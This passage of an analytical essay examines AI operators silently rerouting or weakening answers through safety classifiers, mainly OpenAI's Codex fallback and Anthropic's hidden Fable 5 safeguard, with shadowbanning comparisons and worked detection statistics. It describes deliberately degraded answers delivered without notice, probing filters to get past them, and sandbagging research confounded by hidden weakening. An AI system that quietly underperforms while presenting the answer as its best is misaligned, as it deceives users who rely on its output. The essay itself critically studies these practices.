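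It is also unclear which switches were mistakes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and Turley's statement extended it to any conversation on sensitive or emotional topics. If the router moves a message about missing a dog that died last year, that is a false positive under the first description but intended under the second. Outsiders didn't know exactly what the classifier's task was, so Lex could show that the router moved harmless messages, but not that the classifier was failing.

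### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex and the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, OpenAI monitored all queries in two stages, first picking out those about cybersecurity and then judging whether they were safe to answer. It also tracked each account's risk level, and people who often did work that could serve attack or defence would have to verify their identity.

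OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) warned that these measures might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". It didn't mention that their requests might go to another model.

A week later, a paying user worked out that this was happening. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user said they had been working with Codex since the morning and noticed in the afternoon that it had become much slower and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logging, and a record from 12 February listed "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" as the model that had answered.

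Another user, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and hoped this was "just a launch day issue". That user may well have been right, but someone whose requests were going to GPT-5.2 could easily have drawn the same conclusion and would then have had no reason to look at a log.

OpenAI then made the switches visible in stages. A user in the same thread reported that OpenAI planned to add notices throughout Codex, so that people would know about the rerouting and could apply for vetted access. During the rollout, OpenAI wrote on its safeguards page that a test version of the command-line tool already had the notices and that all other versions would get them within days. It also confirmed that the substitute was GPT-5.2 and that the name of the model that answered would appear in request logs.

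In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter reported second-hand that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, and that it appeared to be fixed. The comment doesn't explain how OpenAI found the bug. OpenAI could have found it without user reports, because a sudden jump in the number of flags would show up in its own logs even if none were labeled as errors. A steady rate of wrong flags would be much harder to spot that way.

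OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect a "very small portion" of traffic, but that could still be a lot of people. The Codex app for Mac quickly reached a million downloads, according to thezvi, and 0.1% of a million users is 1,000.

By the end of April, users were sending a different kind of complaint, one that named both the flag and the work it had interrupted. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) lists examples from Codex's public issue tracker. One person was entering a machine-learning competition, and another was rewriting the interface of a video downloader that used their own login cookies. When someone reported being flagged during routine interface work, OpenAI's staff replied that the report would "help us tune our classifier". Staff could at least investigate such a report, whereas a complaint that Codex felt slow and different could have had many causes.

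Vaughan quotes a banner warning of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but the quoted words don't mention a change of model. A user who saw only that banner would know to report a flag, but might still blame GPT-5.3-Codex for GPT-5.2's mistakes.

### A good substitute hides the switch

The Fable 5 user who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* learned of the switch to Opus 4.8 only from the notice. The person in *Ask HN*, by contrast, found the difference "apparent" when the rerouting came back, and could now notice it pretty quickly.

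Both could be right. Codex had become slower as well as different, and the user had a whole morning's work to compare it with. But people who believe they always notice a switch can't count the ones they missed. Users who never noticed a switch don't write posts about it, so such posts can't show what share of users would catch one.

Wrongful rerouting might leave little evidence even when the substitute model is clearly weaker. Suppose a filter wrongly reroutes 100 of 10,000 harmless requests, and one request in ten is hard. Both models handle all the easy requests, but the main model solves 80% of the hard ones and the substitute only 40%.

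| | Stay with the main model | Go to the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9,900 | 100 |
| Hard requests | 990 | 10 |
| Failed answers | 198 | 6 |

Of the 100 people whose requests the filter rerouted, 94 get a good answer. The other six get a bad one, as do 198 people whose requests stayed with the main model. A user who blamed rerouting for every bad answer would therefore be right about 3% of the time. The main model would probably have failed on two of the six rerouted requests anyway, so rerouting causes only about four bad answers.

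An announced fallback would have given all 100 people the same answers as the silent one. It would also have told them about the fallback, including the four with spoiled answers, who most needed to try again. Silent rerouting is arguably still better than a visible block, which would have left all 100 people without an answer, while rerouting spoiled only four.

Engineers who run mail systems have long argued over a similar trade-off. When a message arrives with faulty formatting, the receiving server can refuse it or quietly repair it. According to Klensin, supporters of refusal say it is the only way to get the faulty software fixed, while supporters of repair reply that users prefer their mail to get through. In silent rerouting, the fault is in the operator's own filter, but a good substitute similarly prevents the complaints that might lead someone to fix it.

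Users can detect a long switch more easily than a short one. Suppose a developer's usual model completes 90% of tasks and the substitute completes 80%. The developer would need to record roughly 200 results from each model to detect the difference reliably. OpenAI's early safeguards for Codex could affect a whole account, so a busy developer might collect that many results in a few weeks. A ChatGPT user whose message the router moved for a single reply would have only one result from the substitute, which is too few to detect the difference.

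Suspicion of a switch also makes other complaints harder to interpret. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become hard to control, while GPT-5.5 worked normally. The user couldn't tell whether the cause was "a regression, a routing issue, or some change in model behavior".

OpenAI has also had trouble with such complaints. In October 2025, before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its Codex team investigated reports that the agent was getting worse. Tibo (2025) wrote in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large problem that would explain a consistent decline. It blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some encouraged by new features. Even with full access to its own systems, the team had to separate several causes. If a classifier had silently rerouted some of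 the users who complained, the team would have had one more cause to identify, and the users couldn't have said which complaints were due to rerouting.

### Finding the traces

In both AI cases, users discovered the switch because the model's name was visible somewhere. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user who had selected only GPT-5.5 learned from usage data that Codex was also using GPT-5.4, though nothing suggests that a safety classifier was involved.

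Users can't count on such traces, because the operator controls them. If Codex's log had recorded the requested model instead of the one that answered, the person in *Ask HN* would have found "gpt-5.3-codex" and probably concluded that the service was temporarily performing poorly. OpenAI instead logged the model that answered and documented the log entry as a way to check. This does disclose the rerouting, but only to people who already suspect something and know where to look.

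Users who check for rerouting can also miss it. Vaughan gives a one-line command that sends Codex a trivial request and prints the name of the model that answered. This detects rerouting that applies to the whole account. But if the classifier judges each request separately, the trivial request will go to the normal model, even if the system rerouted the user's previous request.

OpenAI planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. This should be much better for users, since one suspicious message would no longer affect everything they sent afterwards. It also makes notices more important, because a single rerouted request doesn't cause a prolonged slowdown that someone might investigate.

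The people who find traces of rerouting are unlikely to be typical of those whose requests the filter wrongly reroutes. Suppose the filter makes 1,000 such mistakes, 100 affecting security engineers and 900 affecting everyone else. If 20% of the engineers check a log and report the problem, but only 1% of the others do, the operator gets 20 reports from engineers and 9 from everyone else. Engineers then file more than two thirds of the reports, though they were affected by only a tenth of the mistakes. An operator that relied on these reports would probably loosen its rules for security work first and leave most of the mistakes uncorrected. If everyone saw a notice that their request had been rerouted and 5% of each group complained, the operator would get 5 reports from engineers and 45 from the others.

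Notices remove only some of this bias. In July 2026, when Codex users had been getting notices for months, Vaughan observed that those reporting false flags were disproportionately security professionals and infrastructure engineers. The classifier may well flag them more often, since ordinary work on logins or network traffic resembles an attack. But they also tend to know how to file a report on a public issue tracker. The tracker alone can't separate these two explanations, but OpenAI could do so by comparing the users in a random sample of flags with the users who complained.

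The bias may be more serious in ChatGPT. The people who traced the router were curious or annoyed enough to test it, but OpenAI built it for people in acute distress, who are much less likely to look up a model's name. If the stricter model handled some of their messages badly, they might stop writing, and OpenAI would have no complaint to link to the switch.

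## Quiet quality reduction: hidden demotion and weakened answers

The person in *Ask HN* caught OpenAI's silent rerouting because a log showed a model they hadn't chosen. Quiet quality reduction leaves no such clue, because the chosen model still answers, only worse than it could. Similarly, a social network can leave a post up under its author's name but show it to fewer people. Models often give poor answers and posts often get little attention for ordinary reasons, so the person affected has little evidence, beyond the poor result itself, of whether it was deliberate.

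### The chance that a poor answer is deliberate

Anthropic estimated that a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Suppose the safeguard made every one of those answers poor, and that 5% of all other answers are poor anyway. Out of ten million answers, 3,000 would be poor because of the filter and about 500,000 for other reasons. The chance that any particular poor answer is due to the filter is then

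0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%,

or about one in 170. A user who blames the model's ordinary limitations will be right more than 99% of the time. And if half of the filter's flags are correct, only about 0.3% of poor answers come from a false positive.

These are averages, and some users could guess much better. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would weaken 30% of their requests and cause about 90% of their poor answers. If they sent ten times the average, it would weaken 3% of their requests and cause about 38% of their poor answers.

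A rival laboratory building a very large model would know that it was a likely target, but someone training a small model for their own product wouldn't know whether the filter applied to them. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that code for loading data or spreading training across several processors follows the same patterns at either scale, so a classifier can't infer from it how big the model will be. People flagged by mistake therefore had less reason to suspect the filter than the people it was meant to catch.

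### What a test would cost

A suspicious user could try to measure the weakening. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 70% of some kind of task and the filter cuts this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials with the filter and the same number without it.

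| Success rate without the filter | Success rate with it | Trials needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90 |
| 70% | 60% | 350 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% | 69% | 33,000 |

The last row matters because an average over all the test tasks can hide the filter's effect. If the filter fires on a tenth of the tasks and lowers success on those by ten points, the average falls by only one point. The tester can't separate out the affected tasks because nothing marks them.

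Even 700 trials are a lot when each one involves writing and running model-training code. If each took half an hour to run and grade, the test would take 350 hours. Careful testing would also produce false alarms. If 1,000 unaffected developers each ran the test, about 25 would find a statistically significant fall in quality by chance.

A user also has no unfiltered model on which to run the other half of the trials. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 wouldn't help much, since the two models differ anyway. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a commenter argued that foreign competitors would work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full-strength model do AI research might struggle to recognise the weakened version.

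A tester could get around this by posing the same programming problem in two ways, once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. If Fable did worse on the first version, the filter might be responsible, or that version might be harder. The tester could check by giving both versions to a model without the filter and seeing whether the gap disappeared. But that requires four sets of trials, or about 2,700 trials in total to detect a ten-point effect. A large company could run that many trials, but the student from the first section or a small research group probably couldn't.

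### Reduced reach on social networks

Social media users have faced this problem for much longer than users of AI models. They call it shadowbanning when a platform hides an account or its posts from other people, or shows them less often, without telling the owner. If hardly anyone sees a post, it may have been shadowbanned or it may just be uninteresting.

Gabriel Nicholas's 2022 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning*, included a survey of American social media users. About 9% believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the previous year. Men, Republicans and Hispanic users were overrepresented among them. Platforms may have demoted these groups more often, or their members may have been quicker to suspect it. The survey can't show which, because respondents had no reliable way to check whether they had been shadowbanned.

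Researchers have tried to check from outside. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, from 2021, Erwan Le Merrer, Benoît Morgan and Gilles Trédan looked for visible signs of hiding on Twitter, such as accounts that didn't appear in search. They collected data on more than 2.5 million profiles and found such signs for about 2.3% of randomly chosen accounts. Twitter had sometimes blamed bugs. But the restricted accounts tended to cluster among people who interacted with one another, which would be very unlikely if a bug struck accounts at random. (A bug that affected particular conversations might also produce clusters.)

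Kokil Jaidka, Subhayan Mukerjee and Yphtach Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for their 2023 article *Silenced on social media*. They found that shadowbans were generally rare, but more likely for accounts that behaved like bots and less likely for verified accounts. Twitter was also more likely to push down replies from accounts that posted offensive or political tweets, whether from the left or the right.

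The survey's 9% and the audit's 2.3% don't describe the same people, because the survey covered a whole year and several platforms, while the audit checked one platform over a shorter period. If they did, at most about a quarter of those who believed they had been shadowbanned would be right. The comparison still suggests that belief is a poor guide to who is affected.

These audits could find only hiding that leaves an outward sign. If a platform quietly ranked someone's posts lower in their followers' feeds, a search test wouldn't reveal it. The audits also counted interventions rather than mistakes. An outsider who finds a bot-like account missing from search doesn't know whether it really is a bot, so they can't label the intervention as correct or mistaken.

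Danny Mekić's dispute with X, formerly Twitter, established a mistake, but only after much effort. In October 2023 Mekić shared a news article criticising the European Commission's proposed law against child sexual abuse material. X's automated systems wrongly connected the post with child sexual exploitation, and X restricted the account's visibility without telling Mekić, who found out because other people had trouble finding the account through search. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber, and failed in its duty under the Digital Services Act to explain the restriction. In a separate privacy case, the court ordered X to provide information about its automated decision-making.

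The classifier confused criticism of a law about abuse with abuse. If X had sent a notice naming the post, Mekić could have explained the mistake in one sentence. Mekić studies law and technology and was unusually well equipped to pursue the matter. Most people who shared the same article and got little response would probably have assumed nobody was interested.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 described three classifiers but didn't mention another safeguard. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the outcry that followed to page 13 of the system card, the safety document published with the model. There Anthropic disclosed that it would make the model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier (most advanced) language models, and that users wouldn't see when this happened.

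Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small set of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic expected these methods to change little about the model except its ability to help build frontier models, and said the model would still respond helpfully.

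Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) later reports that prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic monitored because they appeared to distress the model. The released version no longer increased these signs of distress. Anthropic made this change out of concern for the model's welfare, but the change may also have made the weakening harder to notice, since users are more likely to suspect something is wrong when a model's reasoning keeps failing.

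Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Goldman reported criticism from open-source developers, former Anthropic employees and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Some objected to the secrecy, while others objected to Anthropic keeping its best model's help with AI research for itself, which it would also be doing with a visible filter.

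Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June. The table compares the new section 1.5 with the original, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* preserves.

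| | Original, 9 June | Revision, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers, with its effectiveness limited | In Anthropic's main apps, the latest Opus model answers; on the API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| What the user or developer learns | Nothing | The apps name the model that answered; the API gives a reason and a category |
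| Examples of the work it targets | Systems for the first, largest stage of training; infrastructure for training across many machines; design of AI chips | The same |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure, but it "should not impact the vast majority" of AI development or research |
| Precision | Anthropic will keep improving it | Anthropic will work to improve it, having put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner |

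The new version probably flagged more than 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

A visible filter could make more false positives than a hidden one and still leave the operator better informed. Suppose the hidden filter made 1,500 mistakes in ten million requests and the visible one made 15,000. With the invented probabilities for the steps between a mistake and an error label, the operator would get 0.06 labels from the hidden filter and 540 from the visible one. The second figure is probably too high for an announced fallback, because it uses the rate for visible blocks. Users would also lose less from each visible mistake, because they could rephrase the request, try another company's model or take into account that Opus did the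 work.

### Suspicion among people who weren't affected

Once people know that an operator weakens some answers, they can attribute any poor answer to deliberate weakening. According to Goldman, developers had already complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code had made the tool worse. After the Fable 5 disclosure, Futurism reported that researchers were accusing Anthropic of shadowbanning them. One group said the model's moderation filters were already affecting its work on running AI models on graphics processors.

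That group may have been right. But if it saw notices, one of the openly announced filters was responsible, and if it saw none, it could not tell the hidden safeguard from the model's ordinary failures.

Such suspicions could lead users to send an operator many reports, most of them mistaken. Suppose that a tenth of the 500,000 ordinary poor answers in the example above, or 50,000, concern AI development. If 2% of the people who received them reported that the operator had weakened the answer, the operator would get 1,000 mistaken reports. The same reporting rate among the 3,000 people who received weakened answers would add 60 correct reports, so only about 6% of the total would be correct.

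The operator could sort these reports quite easily, because its own log lists the requests that the filter flagged. It could discard the 1,000 and examine the 60. If half the flags were wrong, about 30 of those 60 reports would lead it to false positives. But a report that "the code runs slowly" doesn't explain why the request was harmless, so a reviewer would still have to work that out.

Replying is harder, because an operator that tells the 1,000 unaffected people that no filter touched their requests must either lie to the other 60 or reveal the intervention by answering them differently. To keep its interventions secret without lying, it has to refuse to answer anyone, and then the 1,000 have no reason to stop suspecting it. An operator that sends notices doesn't have this problem, because users who trust it to send one every time can conclude from the lack of a notice that no filter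 intervened.

Operators can also talk people out of correct suspicions. Kelley Cotter, who studied how Instagram influencers understood the platform's algorithm, called this "black box gaslighting". A platform that knows far more than its users about how its system works can deny their account of it and make them doubt what they have observed.

Suspicion can also keep people from using the model at all, and people who don't use it don't send error reports. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its author's conversations with many friends doing safety-motivated research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable at all. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly explains that he couldn't trust the model for work on building models. He credits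 Anthropic for the quick change but adds that it didn't fully restore trust.

### What outsiders could and couldn't measure

Critics expected the hidden safeguard to stay inaccurate for longer than the visible ones. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, user complaints had helped make Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and a hidden filter wouldn't attract such complaints. The essay also warned that the safeguard could gradually cover more subjects without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. Users might sense that the model had become worse, but they wouldn't know whether the cause was a wider filter or something else.

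Fable 5 had both kinds of filter at the same time, so the difference in what outsiders could learn is unusually clear. One person measured how often the biology filter fired on harmless requests, using 120 exam questions. For the hidden safeguard, outsiders had only Anthropic's estimate of how often it would act (0.03%), and no estimate of how often it would be wrong.

Anthropic said that hidden safeguards had allowed it to launch with "very few false positives". A filter that acts on 0.03% of traffic will almost certainly have few false positives as a share of harmless requests, because the rate would be only about 0.03% even if every flag were wrong. Anthropic didn't publish the hidden safeguard's precision, and outsiders couldn't estimate it because they couldn't see any flags.

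The hidden safeguard might not have stayed imprecise. It lasted about two days, too short a time to show whether its precision would have improved or declined. Anthropic could also have audited the flags in its stored traffic. The visible replacement didn't provide a quick comparison, because Anthropic suspended the whole model on 12 June.

The outcry began when people read the system card, so the reversal doesn't show that users can detect a hidden filter, either. If Anthropic had left the passage out, the same safeguard might have run for months, and developers would have had only their impressions of the model's performance. Publishing the policy gave Anthropic feedback on whether to hide interventions at all, but not on which requests the classifier had misjudged.

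The visible version has since become easier to track. Anthropic gives these refusals their own category, "frontier_llm", in its developer documentation and acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Developers can count these refusals and examine each one. By September 2026, Anthropic said this was one of the categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives. That is encouraging, but a filter that seldom flags anything will produce few false positives even if many of its flags are wrong.

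The examples on Anthropic's current help page also include writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips, which the June system card didn't mention. Both lists are only examples, so the safeguard may not cover more than before. But someone who does that kind of work can now find out whether it is covered by sending a request and seeing whether a notice appears. With the original safeguard, they would have needed hundreds of trials.

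### Experiments and benchmarks on a weakened model

Benchmarks show how valuable a record of each intervention can be. Anthropic tested its models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, with five attempts at each. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts (about 93 of 445), a safeguard fired and Opus finished the task.

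Without that record, the scores wouldn't have clearly shown that a filter was affecting a fifth of the attempts, even to Anthropic, which had the unfiltered comparison that its customers lacked. If we treat the attempts as independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos and Fable about one time in nine.

Outside testers also used fallback records to separate the two models' work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus answered the questions that Fable's safeguards refused. The score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, so Opus had supplied the right answer to nearly 38% of all the questions. Evaluators of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, found a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed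 by itself and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus.

A hidden safeguard would make this kind of separation impossible. FrontierSWE, a benchmark in Anthropic's system card, consists of 17 very long engineering problems, some of which involve AI research, such as designing new ways to train a model. With five attempts at each problem, an evaluator gets 85 results. If the safeguard had weakened ten of them, the evaluator would have seen only a lower score and might have told readers that Fable was mediocre at this kind of work.

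Experiments that use the model as a tool could go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to write the code for two training methods, one that runs on a single machine and one that needs many, and compares the results. The filter mistakes the second method for frontier development, so that method gets worse code and loses the comparison. Repeating the experiment won't correct this if the filter fires on the second method every time. The researcher could abandon the better method, and nobody would connect that decision with a classifier's mistake.

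Hidden weakening can also mislead safety researchers who study whether AI models might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability. A tester who found that Fable 5 did suspiciously badly at AI development could have taken this as evidence that the model had its own reasons to hold back, when in fact Anthropic had weakened it. A tester who didn't suspect sandbagging might have concluded that the model was less capable of speeding up AI research than it really was, and so underestimated the risk that Anthropic gave as the reason for the safeguard.

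When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it promised notices for future requests. The statement Willison reproduced doesn't mention notifying people whose answers Anthropic had already weakened. Someone who used Fable 5 for machine-learning work on 9 or 10 June might therefore still not know whether to repeat that work. Anthropic was able to tell them, at least while it kept the traffic.

### Claude's constitution and the promise not to hide

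*Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly went against Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The constitution asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic trained the model towards that standard and then added a system that pushed its answers away from it.

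Anthropic could reply that the constitution governs what the model chooses to do, and that the model didn't choose this. That might clear the model of dishonesty, but it makes no difference to a user who relied on the promise, because the user receives the output of the whole system and can't tell which part made the answer worse.

Forethought also worries about other ways a company could use the same technique. A model trained to be impartial could start to favour a particular company or government whenever a classifier recognised certain subjects. A company could apply the change only to one political party's supporters, or to a single person, and withdraw it quickly. Such a change would be far easier to hide than a change to the model's published training goals. Governments that have pressed social networks to hide or promote certain speech could press AI companies to do something similar.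 Forethought doesn't claim that any company has done these things.

It proposes two voluntary commitments. In the first, a company would pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation could then reasonably report it publicly. The company would also have to disclose any such interventions prominently, rather than in an obscure part of a system card.

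In the second, a company would extend its published standards to everything that shapes an answer, including classifiers and any changes they trigger. It could declare that its existing constitution applies equally to the deployed system, or write a separate "system spec". Forethought expects outside verification to follow eventually, and concedes that until then these promises offer only fairly weak protection.

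The two commitments would have different effects on error labels. Under the first, Anthropic, which had disclosed its safeguard, could arguably have kept it hidden from individual users by describing the policy in the launch announcement instead of on page 13. Everyone would have known that some answers were worse on purpose, but the people affected still wouldn't have known which ones. The second would have required more, because Claude's constitution calls for the shortfall to be clear in the response itself. A researcher whose harmless request set off the filter would then have known which request to complain about.

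## Why operators hide interventions, and whether the reasons hold

An operator that notifies every user affected by an intervention also notifies the people it was right to stop. Abusers then learn which attempts failed, which helps them plan the next one. The operator often can't notify only the honest users, because their requests can look the same as an abuser's.

### The case for a hidden filter

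Anthropic argued along these lines in June 2026, when it gave up the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that this takes time. It said it could target invisible ones "more narrowly" and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". In the full statement, which frb copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company added that a visible filter would be easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

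Visibility affects false positives through the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a filter blocks as a precaution. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it explained that someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only this band, not the dangerous requests beyond it. An operator that expects more people to get slightly past the filter needs a wider band.

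Suppose dangerous requests normally score above 0.9. Each month, 300 harmless requests also score above 0.9, and another 700 score between 0.6 and 0.9. If abusers can't tell when the filter fires, the operator might risk a threshold of 0.9 and wrongly flag 300 requests a month. If they can tell, and the operator expects them to lower their scores by as much as 0.3, it needs a threshold of 0.6 and wrongly flags 1,000. In this example, secrecy prevents 700 false positives a month.

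Some of Anthropic's critics accepted much of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the hidden safeguard a bad mistake, but also says that, judged purely by the answers users would get, hiding it was the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements.

### Vague refusals of card payments

Payment companies practice a milder form of secrecy. When a card payment fails, Stripe sends the merchant a code, and its documentation explains what to tell the customer. The merchant can tell customers that they typed the wrong card number or that their card has expired. But the merchant should present the refusal as a generic decline if Stripe suspects fraud, if someone has reported the card lost or stolen, or if the payment matches the merchant's own block list.

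Stripe doesn't give a reason for this rule. Presumably it doesn't want to tell a thief that the owner has reported the card. The merchant often knows little more than the customer, since Stripe's documentation lists a dozen codes that can mean the card was declined "for an unknown reason".

Declining a payment without explanation offers little support for hidden interventions in AI models, because the customer knows that the payment failed. An honest customer can pay another way or phone the bank, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer from an AI model may rely on it.

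Removing the explanation still damages the feedback chain. Stripe uses the generic code both when a bank refuses a payment without explanation and when Stripe's own fraud filter blocks one. In both cases it advises that the customer contact the card issuer, so a customer wrongly blocked by Stripe's filter may complain to a bank that had nothing to do with the decision. In the invented example of 10,000 false positives, a visible block produced 360 error labels when 90% of users blamed the right filter, but would produce 120 if only 30% did.

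### Was the hidden filter narrower?

Fable 5's safeguard probably did flag fewer requests while it was hidden. Anthropic warned Goldman to expect more false positives after the change, which companies don't like to tell angry customers, although the warning also helped justify the original decision.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how large the difference was, because the company gave no figure for the visible version. The revised system card still says the classifiers "narrowly target" the development of frontier models. Mowshowitz noticed many people on Twitter confidently claiming that the hidden version must have affected much more than the 0.03% of traffic Anthropic had estimated. Anthropic had no way to convince them otherwise, even though they couldn't show that their claim was true.

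The claim of "very few false positives" has a similar weakness. Anthropic made it two days after the release, so it must have relied mostly on tests from before the launch. Even if those tests were good, they can't replace evidence from real traffic.

A shortage of time also doesn't explain the secrecy by itself. Anthropic was in just as much of a hurry with biology, where it says perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It released a very broad biology filter anyway and told users about it. An equally broad filter on machine learning would have interrupted many programmers, who are some of the model's main customers. That may be why Anthropic treated the two subjects differently, although it hasn't said so.

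### Who stays unaware for longer?

A narrow hidden filter has little safety margin, so it works only as long as abusers can't tell what it is doing. Abusers can work this out sooner than honest users because they know what they are asking for.

In the earlier example, there was only about a 0.6% chance that the filter had caused an ordinary user's poor answer. If the same filter caught 90% of an abuser's requests, the abuser could be about 99% sure after one poor answer that the filter had caused it.

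The claim that secrecy fools only honest people assumes that an abuser can recognise a poor answer. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one commenter doubted that someone who had never seen the model's best AI research could easily distinguish it from the weakened kind. This is the best reply to the claim. An abuser may be sure that a filter exists without knowing which requests get past it. Telling a 70% success rate from a 60% one takes about 350 trials on each side, whereas a notice would reveal the intervention after one request. Another commenter pointed out that so many suspicious requests would give Anthropic a pattern to look for.

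Others in the discussion weren't persuaded. One observed that honest users who want the model's best work also repeat their requests, so the abuser would be hard to identify. If Anthropic looked for repetition, it might flag those honest users too, and a hidden filter that gives people weak answers would give them more reason to repeat themselves.

The reply is also weaker against the people Anthropic was most worried about. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips. Engineers who write software for chips judge it by how fast it runs. They will throw away slow code even if they don't know why it is slow, and they can turn to colleagues and other models. A student who gets a weak answer about machine learning may have nothing to compare it with.

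Secrecy therefore seems to slow abusers down, though probably casual ones more than a well-funded laboratory. It keeps honest users unaware of the interventions for much longer than abusers, since most honest users never look for them.

### Why the biology and cybersecurity filters were visible

Anthropic hid some of its filters but left those against the worst dangers visible, which is puzzling if hiding a filter makes it harder to evade. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises this puzzle in a footnote and describes a hypothetical case in which Fable responds to a request to find software vulnerabilities by returning only basic ones, or none. An attacker would struggle to tell whether the model was withholding results or there was nothing to find.

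A hidden intervention can also mislead a defender. A hospital that asked for a security check and received a false all-clear might leave its systems open to attack. An announced fallback to Opus 4.8 may miss the same vulnerabilities, but the hospital would know that a weaker model did the check and could arrange another. In medicine too, a deliberately poor answer could hurt someone. In these fields, a hidden error can harm an honest user much more than a refusal would.

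A second explanation, more charitable to Anthropic, is that the original filters were broad. When a company has announced that nearly all biology requests will go to another model, an abuser learns almost nothing new from a notice on a biology question. An abuser learns more from a notice when the filter separates similar requests within a subject. But Anthropic kept the notices after it narrowed the biology filter in August, so it evidently thought that a more selective filter could still work when users can see it act.

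Visible filters are also easier for friendly outsiders to test. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for ways around its cybersecurity filter, and they found no general method in more than 1,000 hours of work. When it restored the model in July, it opened another programme for reporting weaknesses. These testers need to know whether an answer is the model's best, and a hidden filter would confuse them as well as abusers. So for the dangers it considered most serious, Anthropic relied on strong filters that outsiders could test, and it used secrecy for a filter it hadn't had time to make strong.

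### When a visible filter catches up

Even if a visible filter has to start out broader, users' reports may help the operator narrow it. Anthropic expected this in June, when it told users how to report mistakes and said their reports helped it tune the classifiers. Whether it is worth starting with a broader filter depends on how quickly the filter improves.

In the safety-margin example, the hidden filter produces 300 false positives every month. The visible one produces 1,000 in the first month, and feedback then reduces that number by 30% a month.

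| Month | Visible filter, that month | Visible filter, running total | Hidden filter, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 343 | 2,533 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 240 | 2,773 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 40 | 3,239 | 3,000 |
| 11 | 28 | 3,267 | 3,300 |

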